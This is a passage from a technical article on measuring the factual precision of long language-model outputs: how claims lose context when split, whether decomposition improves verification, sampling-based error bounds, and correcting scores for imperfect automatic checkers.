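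To test this, they had GPT-4o write the fullest possible version of each claim, or report that nothing was missing. A program then searched for evidence for the short and full versions separately, and a checker judged each version against its own evidence. If the short version passed, the checker also tested whether the short version's evidence supported the full version.

Across the four splitters compared, between 10% and 16% of claims were missing no context. Most of the others got the same verdict with and without the extra context. Between 6.5% and 8.2% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine, passed in short form although neither set of evidence supported the full version. Another 4.4% to 5.9% failed in short form but passed in full. The two groups together made up 11.5% to 13.5% of each splitter's claims. Claimify had the lowest combined share with either search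 engine, by at most two percentage points.

A further 7% to 10% of claims passed in both versions, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with a sentence that describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a checker could accept it based on a page about a building architect named John Miller. The verdict would be right, but the evidence would be about a different person.

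Each version had its own search, so some of the verdicts probably changed because of the search or the checker rather than the context. Still, the rate is much higher than the 3% of claims that readers judged to lack context in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, though those readers judged different texts and answered a different question.

The two groups of changed verdicts largely cancel out in the average score, which would move by one to four points. They matter much more to someone who wants a list of errors. At these rates, 200 claims would include 13 to 16 that passed only because they had lost their context and 9 to 12 that failed only for that reason, compared with just ten real errors in the sea-wall report.

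### Judging the short claim with its context

Rewriting creates a second problem, because a rewritten claim contains several facts and it is unclear which one the checker should judge. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) keeps both versions. Its checker receives the reference document, the short claim and the rewritten claim, and is told to judge only the short claim and use the rewritten one as context. One biography says of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, "He began his wrestling career." The rewriter added that Guerrera is also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, the name of a different wrestler. The rewritten claim failed because of this mistake, but the short claim passed with DnDScore.

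The DnDScore paper tested its method on the biographies by 12 models from the FActScore study, using the same claims throughout. The average score was 35.9% when the checker saw only the short claims, 47.7% when it saw only the rewritten claims, and 51.6% with DnDScore. Compared with judging the short claims alone, DnDScore changed 17% of the verdicts, nearly all of them (16.5% of claims) from false to true. For instance, "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" was judged false alone, because several princes have had that name, but true with its context.

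Only 0.5% of claims changed in the other direction, passing alone but failing with context. For example, "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" failed once the context identified the sitcom as "The Matt Payne Show". Such changes were probably rare because FActScore's program searches only the page of the person the biography is about, so a claim has little chance of passing on a namesake's page. In a web search, lost context could cause many more false acceptances. Wanner and colleagues also expect the methods to differ more when the program has to find the right document itself.

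The paper reports how the scores changed but not whether they moved closer to human verdicts. A rise of nearly 16 points could mean that the old checker wrongly rejected many claims, or that the new one accepts claims too readily when they come with a fuller sentence. The individual examples favor the first explanation, but there are too few to settle the question.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches the context to a claim but counts it separately. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core fact, that France has a population of 64.5 million, and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The checker judges all three parts together and marks any that are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so if only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 2/3, whereas it would score zero as a single claim.

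On 157 of ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, depending on which model ran the system. VeriScore's differed by 8.7 to 9.0 points. When Liu and colleagues scored TriQua's facts without partial credit, the average difference was 9.2 to 10.1 points. Partial credit brought the scores slightly closer to the human ones, but the comparison favors it because the human scores also count small pieces separately.

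### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Splitting a complicated claim should make it easier to check, because each part needs less evidence and less reasoning. But the splitter can make mistakes, and if a claim passes only when all its parts pass, wrongly rejecting one part means rejecting the whole claim.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues point out in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) that earlier results conflict. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced a small model for checking claims against documents, found no consistent gain from splitting, although splitting took two to four times as much computation. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that the effect depends on how the splitter works and which evidence goes with each part. According to Liu and colleagues, *Decomposition Dilemmas* also shows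 that splitting can hurt when a strong checker judges short claims, because the splitter's mistakes carry over into the verdict.

Liu and colleagues got the same result with their own system, TriQua. They used short claims that come with evidence, so no search was needed. F1 was 86.2% when a large model judged the claims whole, 85.9% with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker, which splits text into bare three-part facts. With a smaller model, F1 was 87.6% for whole claims and 83.5% with TriQua. They attributed most of the gap to TriQua rejecting supported claims because it had rejected one part. But in a sample of 50 errors, they also found many faulty or ambiguous labels.

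Akhter and colleagues tested whether matching evidence to each part makes a difference. They took 399 complicated rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A language model then judged whether each rumor was true or false, except those that remained unverified. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumors.

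| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumor, all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts, all the evidence repeated for each, correct verdicts on the parts | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence, correct verdicts on the parts | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches the parts and the verdicts on them are reliable. Both conditions are hard to meet. Splitting with matched evidence but no verdicts scored slightly below using the whole rumor, and the best result came from a model that was given the correct verdict for every part. In practice, the checker has to reach those verdicts itself. When the researchers replaced the correct verdicts with the model's own on a held-out part of the data, the F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence, which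 annotators had still selected by hand, and 0.434 with repeated evidence.

On two other test sets, the model had no matched evidence and no verdicts on the parts. Splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on claims about many subjects and made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19. These results apply most directly to programs that search once for a whole sentence and reuse the evidence for every claim in it.

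Splitting every claim into the same fixed slots can do more damage. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had three small open models look for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how, then combine the answers into a verdict. On FEVER, a test set built from Wikipedia, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Across four test sets, it reduced accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data. When the models checked the extracted evidence against the full claim before deciding, they recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy on average. Dey and Collomosse blame the fixed slots rather than splitting in general, and they didn't test large commercial models.

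Whether splitting helps also depends on what counts as a correct verdict. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and another answer to judge. The models either listed the answer's claims and checked each one, or judged the whole answer using a short list of criteria. On ASQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, whole judgments were more accurate for all four models, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, splitting was more accurate by 0.5 to 3.25 points, a significant difference for two models.

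Half of the answers in the ASQA test covered only part of the reference, so their correct label was "partially supported". Their claims could all be true, so a model that checked only those claims often found nothing wrong. When the three models tested instead split the reference and looked for each of its claims in the answer, their accuracy rose to between 87% and 98%. This test measures recall, so the poor result for splitting the answer is weak evidence about factual precision. On 60 answers that Zhang relabeled with less weight on completeness, splitting beat whole judgments by one or two answers for each of three models, which is too small a difference to show which method is better.

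### One verdict or a list of errors

In most of these experiments, the checker gives a single verdict on a short claim or answer. Judging it whole is a strong baseline for that task and usually takes less work, so splitting must improve the verdicts enough to justify the extra work. For a long text, however, the evaluator needs verdicts on the pieces to calculate precision or find the errors.

Splitting can also make verdicts easier to inspect, even when it makes them less accurate. Dey and Collomosse measured how often the evidence a model cited for a "supported" verdict implied the claim, as judged by another model. With Llama 3.1 8B on one test set of multi-source claims, splitting into slots reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 69.3% but raised the share of sound citations from 34.9% to 66.4%. This share rose in nine of the 12 combinations tested, and in 11 when the model also checked the evidence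 against the full claim.

An evaluator could first judge each sentence whole, with its context, and split only the sentences that fail to find out which part is wrong. In a text as accurate as the sea-wall report, few sentences would need splitting. But if the checker accepts a sentence that contains a false detail, the sentence won't be split and the error will be missed.

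## Checking a random sample of claims and the error bounds it gives

Two postgraduates took about ten hours to check some 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, because they had to understand the cited papers before judging what those papers supported. If each of them checked every claim in that time, they spent about five minutes per claim, and one person would need about 17 hours for the 200 claims in the sea-wall report. DeepFact's specialists, who checked harder material, needed at least 25 minutes per claim.

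An evaluator can save most of this time by checking only 50 of the 200 claims, chosen at random. The result is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. If the checker makes no mistakes, the only uncertainty comes from which claims the evaluator drew.

### The margin of error for 50 claims out of 200

Let *N* be the number of claims on the list (200), *n* the number that the evaluator checks (50), and *p* the true precision. The share of supported claims in the sample equals *p* on average. Its standard error, which is roughly its typical distance from *p*, is

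SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ].

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of one verdict, scored 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Averaging *n* independent verdicts divides that variance by *n*. The last fraction is the *finite-population correction*. It reduces the error because the evaluator never draws the same claim twice, and it reaches zero when the evaluator has checked every claim.

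With *p* at 95%, the standard error is 2.7 points. If the sample share follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true share 95% of the time, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.2 points.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives a margin of error without assuming a bell curve. For a 95% interval, the margin is √[ln(40)/(2*n*)], where *n* is the number of claims sampled. With 50 claims, that is plus or minus 19.2 points, so if the sample scores 96%, an evaluator can conclude only that the report's precision is at least 76.8%.

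The gap between 5 and 19 points has three causes. Hoeffding's formula has no finite-population correction, and without one the normal margin would be 6.0 points. The formula also doesn't include the variance of the verdicts, so its margin must cover the worst case, a precision of 50%, where the normal margin would be 13.9 points. The rest arises because Hoeffding's margin is guaranteed for any list and any sample size, whereas the normal margin is an approximation that needs a reasonably large number of errors in the sample.

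All that Hoeffding's inequality requires is a random draw of values between 0 and 1. It was built for independent draws, but Hoeffding also proved that it remains valid when nothing is drawn twice, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recounts. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, recover some of the lost precision. Their margin is

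√[½ ln(40)] / (√*n* + *A*/√*n*), where *A* = Σ (*i* − 1)/(*N* − *i* + 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*.

Without *A*, the margin is the same as Hoeffding's. For a sample of 50 claims out of 200, *A* is 7.4 and reduces the margin to 16.7 points, but the interval is centered on a slightly different average of the verdicts. The reduction almost disappears when the sample is a tiny fraction of the list.

### Exact intervals

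When every verdict is yes or no, the evaluator needs neither the bell curve nor Hoeffding. If the list contains *K* unsupported claims, the probability that a sample contains exactly *x* of them is

P(*x* | *K*) = C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing colored balls from an urn without putting them back.

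Suppose a random sample of 50 claims from a list of 200 contains three unsupported claims. If the whole list had only three, the sample would catch all of them 1.5% of the time. If the list had 31, the sample would contain three or fewer 2.2% of the time. A 95% interval usually excludes any total that would produce a count this high, or a count this low, less than 2.5% of the time. That leaves totals of 4 to 30 unsupported claims, so the 95% interval for precision is 85% to 98%.

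The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same rule but treats the draws as independent, as if the list were infinitely long. It suits samples from very long lists but is slightly too wide for a list of 200. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that computes the interval for language-model test results. The table shows 95% intervals for precision, in percent.

| Unsupported claims among the 50 | Normal approximation | Hypergeometric | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
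|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 100 | 94.0 to 100 | 92.9 to 100 | 80.8 to 100 |
| 1 | 94.6 to 101.4 | 90.5 to 99.5 | 89.4 to 99.9 | 78.8 to 100 |
| 2 | 91.3 to 100.7 | 88.0 to 99.0 | 86.3 to 99.5 | 76.8 to 100 |
| 3 | 88.3 to 99.7 | 85.0 to 98.0 | 83.5 to 98.7 | 74.8 to 100 |

The normal approximation is unreliable when errors are rare. It can give limits above 100%, and for a sample without errors it gives a precision of 100% with no margin of error. If the report had five unsupported claims, a sample of 50 would miss them all 23% of the time, so the 95% interval would contain the true precision at most 77% of the time. The approximation is fine for planning a sample, but the exact interval is better for published results, especially for accurate texts.

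The hypergeometric formula applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, so it can't be used when a claim can earn partial credit, as in TriQua. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives an interval for this case that doesn't assume a normal distribution and adapts to how much the values vary. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, derive a limit on how narrow any valid interval can be when the values come from a small set of grades.

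Checking more claims narrows the interval slowly. To cut the normal margin for the sea-wall report from 5.2 points to 2, the evaluator would have to check 140 of the 200 claims. Reaching 2 points on a very long list would take 457 checks. Beyond a few thousand claims, the length of the list hardly matters, and a sample of 50 gives a margin of about 6 points whether the list has 5,000 claims or a million.

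### Samples without errors

Suppose all 50 claims in the sample are supported. The report could still contain ten false claims. The chance that a sample misses all ten is

(150/200) × (149/199) × … × (141/191) = 5.2%.

If the report had 11 unsupported claims, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50 would be 3.8%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can therefore say that the report has at most ten unsupported claims, or a precision of at least 95%. (The table gives 94% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.) So a sample of 50 with no unsupported claims can't distinguish a report that has none from the sea-wall report as it stands.

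A long list of claims can be scored by checking a random sample. If a share *q* of the claims is false, a sample of *n* claims misses all the false ones with probability about (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. If 50 sampled claims all turn out to be true, the share of false claims in the full list is at most about 6%, with 95% confidence.

A single error is even harder to find. Random sampling can estimate the average precision with few checks, but it does little to rule out a particular mistake. Suppose the only false claim among the report's 200 is the cost estimate on which the recommendation rests. A random sample of 50 claims has a 25% chance of including it, and the evaluator has to check 190 to have a 95% chance. For the same 95% chance of catching at least one error, the evaluator needs 155 checks if the report has two errors, 90 if it has five, and 51 if it has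 ten.

### Claims from the same response

Checking all 200 claims in a report gives its precision with no sampling error. A model's score is based on many responses, so it also depends on which prompts the evaluator chose. Even after checking every claim in 100 biographies, the evaluator doesn't know how the model would have done on 100 other people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) accounts for this by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set.

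Claims from the same response also tend to be correct or incorrect together. A model usually gets most of a biography right if it has learned a lot about the person, and most of it wrong if it confuses two people. The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two claims from the same response are no more alike than two claims from different responses, and 1 if all the claims in each response get the same verdict.

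Let *m* be the number of claims checked in each response and *v* the variance of one verdict. The variance of the average of *m* verdicts adds up *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of size *rv*:

(1/*m*²) × [*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*] = (*v*/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* is the *design effect*, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 20 claims per response and *r* at 0.1, it is 2.9. If an evaluator checks 20 claims in each of 100 responses, the 2,000 verdicts hold about as much information as 690 independent ones. At 95% precision, the margin is 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 under a formula for independent claims.

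Published figures make it possible to estimate design effects for real texts. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it on 230 finance questions. A program checked every claim, between 28 and 127 per response on average. To calculate intervals, they drew questions at random from the 230, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rates, doing this thousands of times. They drew questions rather than claims because claims within a response are correlated.

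Comparing their intervals with those for independent claims gives the design effect. They count a claim as hallucinated if nothing the system retrieved supports it and outside evidence refutes it. For the six systems with the highest hallucination rates, the design effect on that rate is between 1.4 and 3.6. They also measure the share of claims that are true but have no support in what the system retrieved. For the two systems with the highest shares, Seed-2.1-pro and DuMate, the design effects are about 21 and 17. DuMate's 8,891 claims therefore give as much precision as about 500 independent ones, and *r* is roughly 0.4.

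The difference probably arises because false claims are scattered through a response, while a system that looks up little leaves most of its claims without support. Factual precision measured against a narrow knowledge source may behave more like the second case, since almost all the claims fail in a response on a subject that the source doesn't cover. An evaluator should therefore not use a value of *r* from another test.

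It isn't necessary to know *r* in advance. Miller's formula uses the verdicts themselves. With *s* for each verdict and *s̄* for their overall average,

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *n* is now the total number of verdicts and the sum covers every ordered pair of different verdicts from the same group. If verdicts in a group fall on the same side of the average, their products are positive and the error grows.

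Miller applied this to three tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, where many questions are about the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Chandrahas's software handles such groups by resampling them whole, as Zhou and colleagues did with questions.

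### How many claims to check in each response

An evaluator with a fixed budget can check many claims in a few responses or a few claims in many. The variance of the average score over *R* responses has two parts:

Var = *B*/*R* + (1/*R*) × average of [(1 − *m*/*M*) × *W*/*m*].

*B* is the variance of the responses' true scores, *M* is the number of claims in a response, and *W* is the variance of the verdicts within that response. Checking every claim makes *m* equal to *M* and removes the second part, but reducing the first requires scoring more responses.

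For long responses, the formula simplifies to (*v*/*R*) × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*]. With *r* at 0.1, the bracketed term is 0.28 for five claims per response and 0.145 for 20. Checking 20 claims per response instead of five quadruples the work and cuts the variance by about half. Checking five claims in each of four times as many responses takes the same work and cuts the variance to a quarter.

But a new response costs something before the evaluator has checked any of it, because someone has to read it and learn enough about its subject. Let *a* be this cost and *b* the cost of each claim. For a given budget, the variance is smallest when

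*m* = √[ (*a*/*b*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* ].

If it takes 20 minutes to become familiar with a response and five minutes to check each claim, and *r* is 0.1, the best number of claims to check per response is √(4 × 9) = 6. If *r* is 0.4, it is two or three. The exact number matters little. In the first example, checking three or 12 claims per response would take 12% more time for the same margin of error, and checking 20 would take 39% more.

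Models also give different answers to the same prompt, which adds to the variance between responses. An evaluator who has run out of prompts can reduce this effect by scoring several responses to each one. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so new prompts are better if available. Repeated answers to one prompt also belong in the same cluster, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

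### Pooled claims and the mean over responses

The way an evaluator draws claims also determines what the average estimates. FActScore is a mean over responses, so every response counts equally. If the evaluator instead puts all the claims in one pool and draws from it at random, longer responses contribute more claims and count for more. With *M* for the length of a response's claim list and *f* for its precision,

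pooled share = mean of *f* + Cov(*M*, *f*)/(mean of *M*),

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative if longer responses tend to be less accurate. In the earlier example of a perfect ten-claim text and a 200-claim text scoring 95%, the covariance is −2.375 and the mean length is 105, so the pooled share is 97.5% − 2.3%, or 95.2%. A larger sample from the pool would give a more exact estimate of 95.2% and never approach 97.5%.

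FActScore's mean of response scores probably differs from the pooled share of supported claims for real models. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography are less accurate, which suggests that longer biographies score lower and that pooling would lower a model's score. To estimate FActScore's mean, the evaluator should draw responses at random, check some claims in each, and average the responses' scores. To estimate the pooled share from the same sample, the evaluator has to weight each response's score by the number of claims in the response.

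Both choices are legitimate, because the pooled share measures how often a random claim is wrong and the mean measures how accurate a typical response is. Zhou and colleagues pool claims for the rates they publish for each system, but average over questions when they compare systems.

### Sampling by strata

An evaluator who knows which claims are more likely to be wrong can divide the list into groups, called strata, and sample from each one. The estimate weights each stratum by its share of the list, *w*:

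estimate = Σ *w* × (share supported in the stratum's sample).

Suppose the sea-wall report has 160 background claims, four of them unsupported, and 40 claims about costs, six of them unsupported. A simple random sample of 50 claims has a margin of error of 5.2 points. Sampling each group in proportion to its size, with 40 background claims and 10 cost claims, only reduces the margin to 5.1. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the margin is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here that means checking 32 background claims and 18 cost claims, which gives a margin of 4.6 points.

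The modest gain is typical when precision is high in every stratum. Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, studied the same problem in medicine, where experts read patients' records to check labels that a program had assigned. In simulations, simple random sampling often did about as well as Neyman's method. They estimated the standard deviations from the records already checked. They advise drawing a minimum number of records from each stratum, because a stratum whose first few records all give the same result would otherwise get an estimated standard deviation of zero and never be sampled again.

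Stratifying helps more when the strata differ a lot, as with ChatGPT's FActScores of 80% for the most famous people and 16% for the least famous. In a test made up equally of these two groups, drawing half the sample from each would reduce the variance by 41% if the claims were independent. Claims can also be stratified by position, since later claims are less accurate. Fan and colleagues in effect did this when they drew claims from each of the three turns of a conversation. In most of their subjects, later turns contained more errors, and between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns.

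An evaluator can also use a stratum to look for decisive errors. If the recommendation rests on 30 claims, checking all 30 and a random 20 of the others still takes 50 checks, and it will catch a false cost estimate among the 30. The estimate of precision becomes less accurate, because 20 claims now represent 170. If 5% of those 170 are unsupported, its margin of error is nearly 8 points.

Leaving out the weights biases the estimate, as an example from medicine shows. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, wanted to know how many claims their automatic checker had wrongly accepted. They took 300 accepted claims, and a second model disputed 11 of them. A physician then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, and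 two of the 89. The weighted estimate is

(289/300) × 2/89 + (11/300) × 3/11 = 3.2%,

with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Simply dividing the five errors by the 100 claims gives 5%. Masimov and colleagues write that this would overstate the rate about threefold, but on their own figures it is 1.6 times too high. The disputed claims were wrong 12 times as often as the others, so a second model's disagreement is a useful guide to where a person should look.

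### Stopping early

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% risk of missing the true value when it is calculated once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If an evaluator checks claims one by one and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough or the score looks good, the risk can exceed 5%, because each extra look is another chance to stop at an interval that misses the true value.

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each check, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. It stays valid even if the evaluator looks at the result after every claim and stops for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct one for lists of yes-or-no verdicts. Their method assigns a starting probability, called a prior, to every possible number of unsupported claims and updates these probabilities after each check. The interval keeps every number whose starting probability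 is less than 20 times its updated probability. A poor prior makes the interval wider but never invalid, and the interval shrinks to a single value once the evaluator has checked the whole list. In their example of an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most of the balls were green.

If all the starting probabilities are equal, the rule reduces to keeping every *K* for which

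(*n* + 1) × P(*x* | *K*) > 0.05,

where P is the hypergeometric probability from above. After 50 checks of the sea-wall report without an error, the sequence still allows up to 22 unsupported claims, or a precision of 89%. The ordinary two-sided interval allows 12, or 94%. To show that precision is at least 95%, the evaluator would need 98 checks in a row without an error, instead of 56 if the number had been fixed in advance. The option to stop early is therefore expensive when a report is good. It pays off when the early checks go badly, because the evaluator can give up on a poor report after a few dozen claims.

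Hahn and colleagues compare Bayesian credible intervals with Tze Leung Lai's older version of the same rule, which applies to very long lists. After 50 checks without an error, Lai's rule gives a lower bound on precision of 87%, and the credible interval gives 93%. They prefer the credible interval because it is narrower and needs no adjustment for repeated looks at the results. But its guarantee is weaker, because the 95% is an average over all the precision values the evaluator thought possible beforehand. For a report with a particular precision, an evaluator who chooses when to stop can be wrong more than 5% of the time.

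These methods are easy to misapply. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates for collections of computer code. Its rule labels a collection clean if the upper limit on its error rate is below a set tolerance, dirty if the lower limit is above the tolerance, and otherwise requires more checks. In the paper's worked example, 7 of 2,500 items fail, the interval is given as 0.13% to 0.48%, and the collection passes with a tolerance of 0.5%. But even the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid only for a single look at the results, has an upper limit of 0.58%. The paper's own formula gives an upper limit of about 0.83%, so the checks should continue.

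### Samples in published tests

In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues use 100 three-turn conversations each for legal, medical and research questions, and check five randomly chosen claims from every response. That makes at most 1,500 claims per model and subject, and fewer when responses are short. They call this number "reliable and statistically meaningful", but report no confidence intervals.

If the claims were independent, a hallucination rate of 30% would have a margin of error of 2.3 points. But the 1,500 claims come from 100 conversations, and models repeat their own earlier mistakes. With 15 claims per conversation and *r* at 0.1, the design effect is 2.4 and the margin is 3.6 points. With *r* at 0.2, the margin is 4.5 points.

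This affects some of their comparisons. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 28.8% of claims with low reasoning effort and in 33.5% with medium effort. The 4.7-point difference is larger than the 3.4-point margin for independent claims but smaller than the 5.2-point margin with *r* at 0.1. If the model tends to make errors on the same questions at both effort levels, comparing the results question by question, as Miller recommends, would narrow the margin. Without the individual verdicts, a reader can't tell whether medium effort was worse.

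When *r* is 0.1, five claims per response is close to the best number. Taking the same number from nearly every response keeps long answers from dominating the rate. Fan and colleagues also argue that it reduces the advantage of a model that writes fewer, less informative claims. This is doubtful, because such a model still gets a better rate if its few claims are safe ones, even though a fixed sample gives it the same weight as the others.

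Zhou and colleagues had a program check all the claims in AgenticFinBench and used a sample to test the program. Finance experts labeled 2,126 randomly drawn claims for support in the retrieved material, and 1,372 for whether outside evidence confirmed them. The 2,126 claims came from 1,800 responses, little more than one each, so there is almost no clustering within responses. But the responses answer only 100 questions, so there are about 21 claims per question. The program agreed with the experts on 92.3% of the 2,126 claims, a figure for which Zhou and colleagues give no interval. The margin of error would be 1.1 points if the claims were independent, and 2.0 points if claims about the same question had a correlation of 0.1.

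Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 claims that their checker had rejected but only 100 of the 14,274 it had accepted. This puts the human effort where errors are concentrated, but leaves it uncertain how many accepted claims are wrong. Their interval implies between 95 and 963. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, since the same claim could recur across their repeated runs. Two of the five errors the physician found were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers.

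## Correcting for a checker that makes mistakes

A larger sample gives a more exact estimate of the share of claims the checker accepts. If the checker makes mistakes, that share differs from factual precision, and checking more claims doesn't reduce the difference.

Suppose a model's true precision is 95%. An automatic checker accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.80. On average, it accepts 91.25% of the model's claims. With 200 independent claims, the margin of error is 3.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval contains the true precision only about half the time. With 2,000, the margin is 1.2 points and the interval almost never contains it.

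### How the two error rates shift the score

Let *p* be the true precision, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Supported claims make up a share *p* of the list, and the checker accepts a share *Se* of them. Unsupported claims make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and it accepts a share 1 − *Sp* of those. The share of claims it accepts, *A*, is therefore

*A* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*).

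The table applies this to the checker above.

| True precision | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.25% | 1% | 91.25% | −3.75 points |
| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 8% | 65% | +5 points |

The bias is zero only if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel, which happens when *p* equals (1 − *Sp*)/[(1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)]. Here that is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Even then, the checker misjudges eight claims in 100, four in each direction.

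For a model with 80% precision, this checker's average would match the human score exactly. It would underrate a more precise model and overrate a less precise one. Gemma, one of Lage and Ostermann's checkers, showed this pattern when it scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT too high and PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three, too low. For the same reason, FActScore's small error rates are weak evidence about new models.

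The checker's mistakes also shrink the differences between models' scores. The models at 95% and 60% true precision are 35 points apart, but their measured scores differ by only 26.25 points, which is 35 × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). The factor *Se* + *Sp* − 1, called Youden's index or *J*, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often.

### Inverting the formula

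If the two rates are known, the evaluator can solve the formula for *p*:

*p* = (*A* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

For a score of 91.25%, this gives 0.7125/0.75, or 95%. For a score of 65%, it gives 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

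The evaluator has to estimate both rates from a calibration set of claims that have both a human label and a checker verdict. Errors in these estimates can produce impossible results. If the checker above accepted 97% of a model's claims, the corrected precision would be 102.7%. Lee and colleagues limit their intervals to the range from 0% to 100%.

The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

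Var = [ *A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of claims that only the checker judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the calibration set. Running the checker on more claims shrinks only the first term, because the other two shrink only if people label more claims. Dividing by *J*² multiplies the whole sum by 1.8 when *J* is 0.75 and by 25 when it is 0.2.

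Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

A valid interval can still be wider than the one from the human labels alone. Suppose people label 100 random claims from the model with 95% precision, and the checker judges so many others that its sampling error is negligible. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of 6.0 points, while the 100 human labels alone give 4.3 points, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the checker.

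Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to help at all. At 90%, it helps when precision is between 17% and 83%. By the same formula, when precision is 95%, both rates must be at least about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

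### Estimating specificity when few claims are false

Estimating a checker's specificity requires unsupported claims, and good reports contain few. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, had two qualified people compare 100 random claims with their cited sources. They found 82 supported and 5 not supported. The instructions had a separate label for claims whose source would not load, which probably accounts for the other 13.

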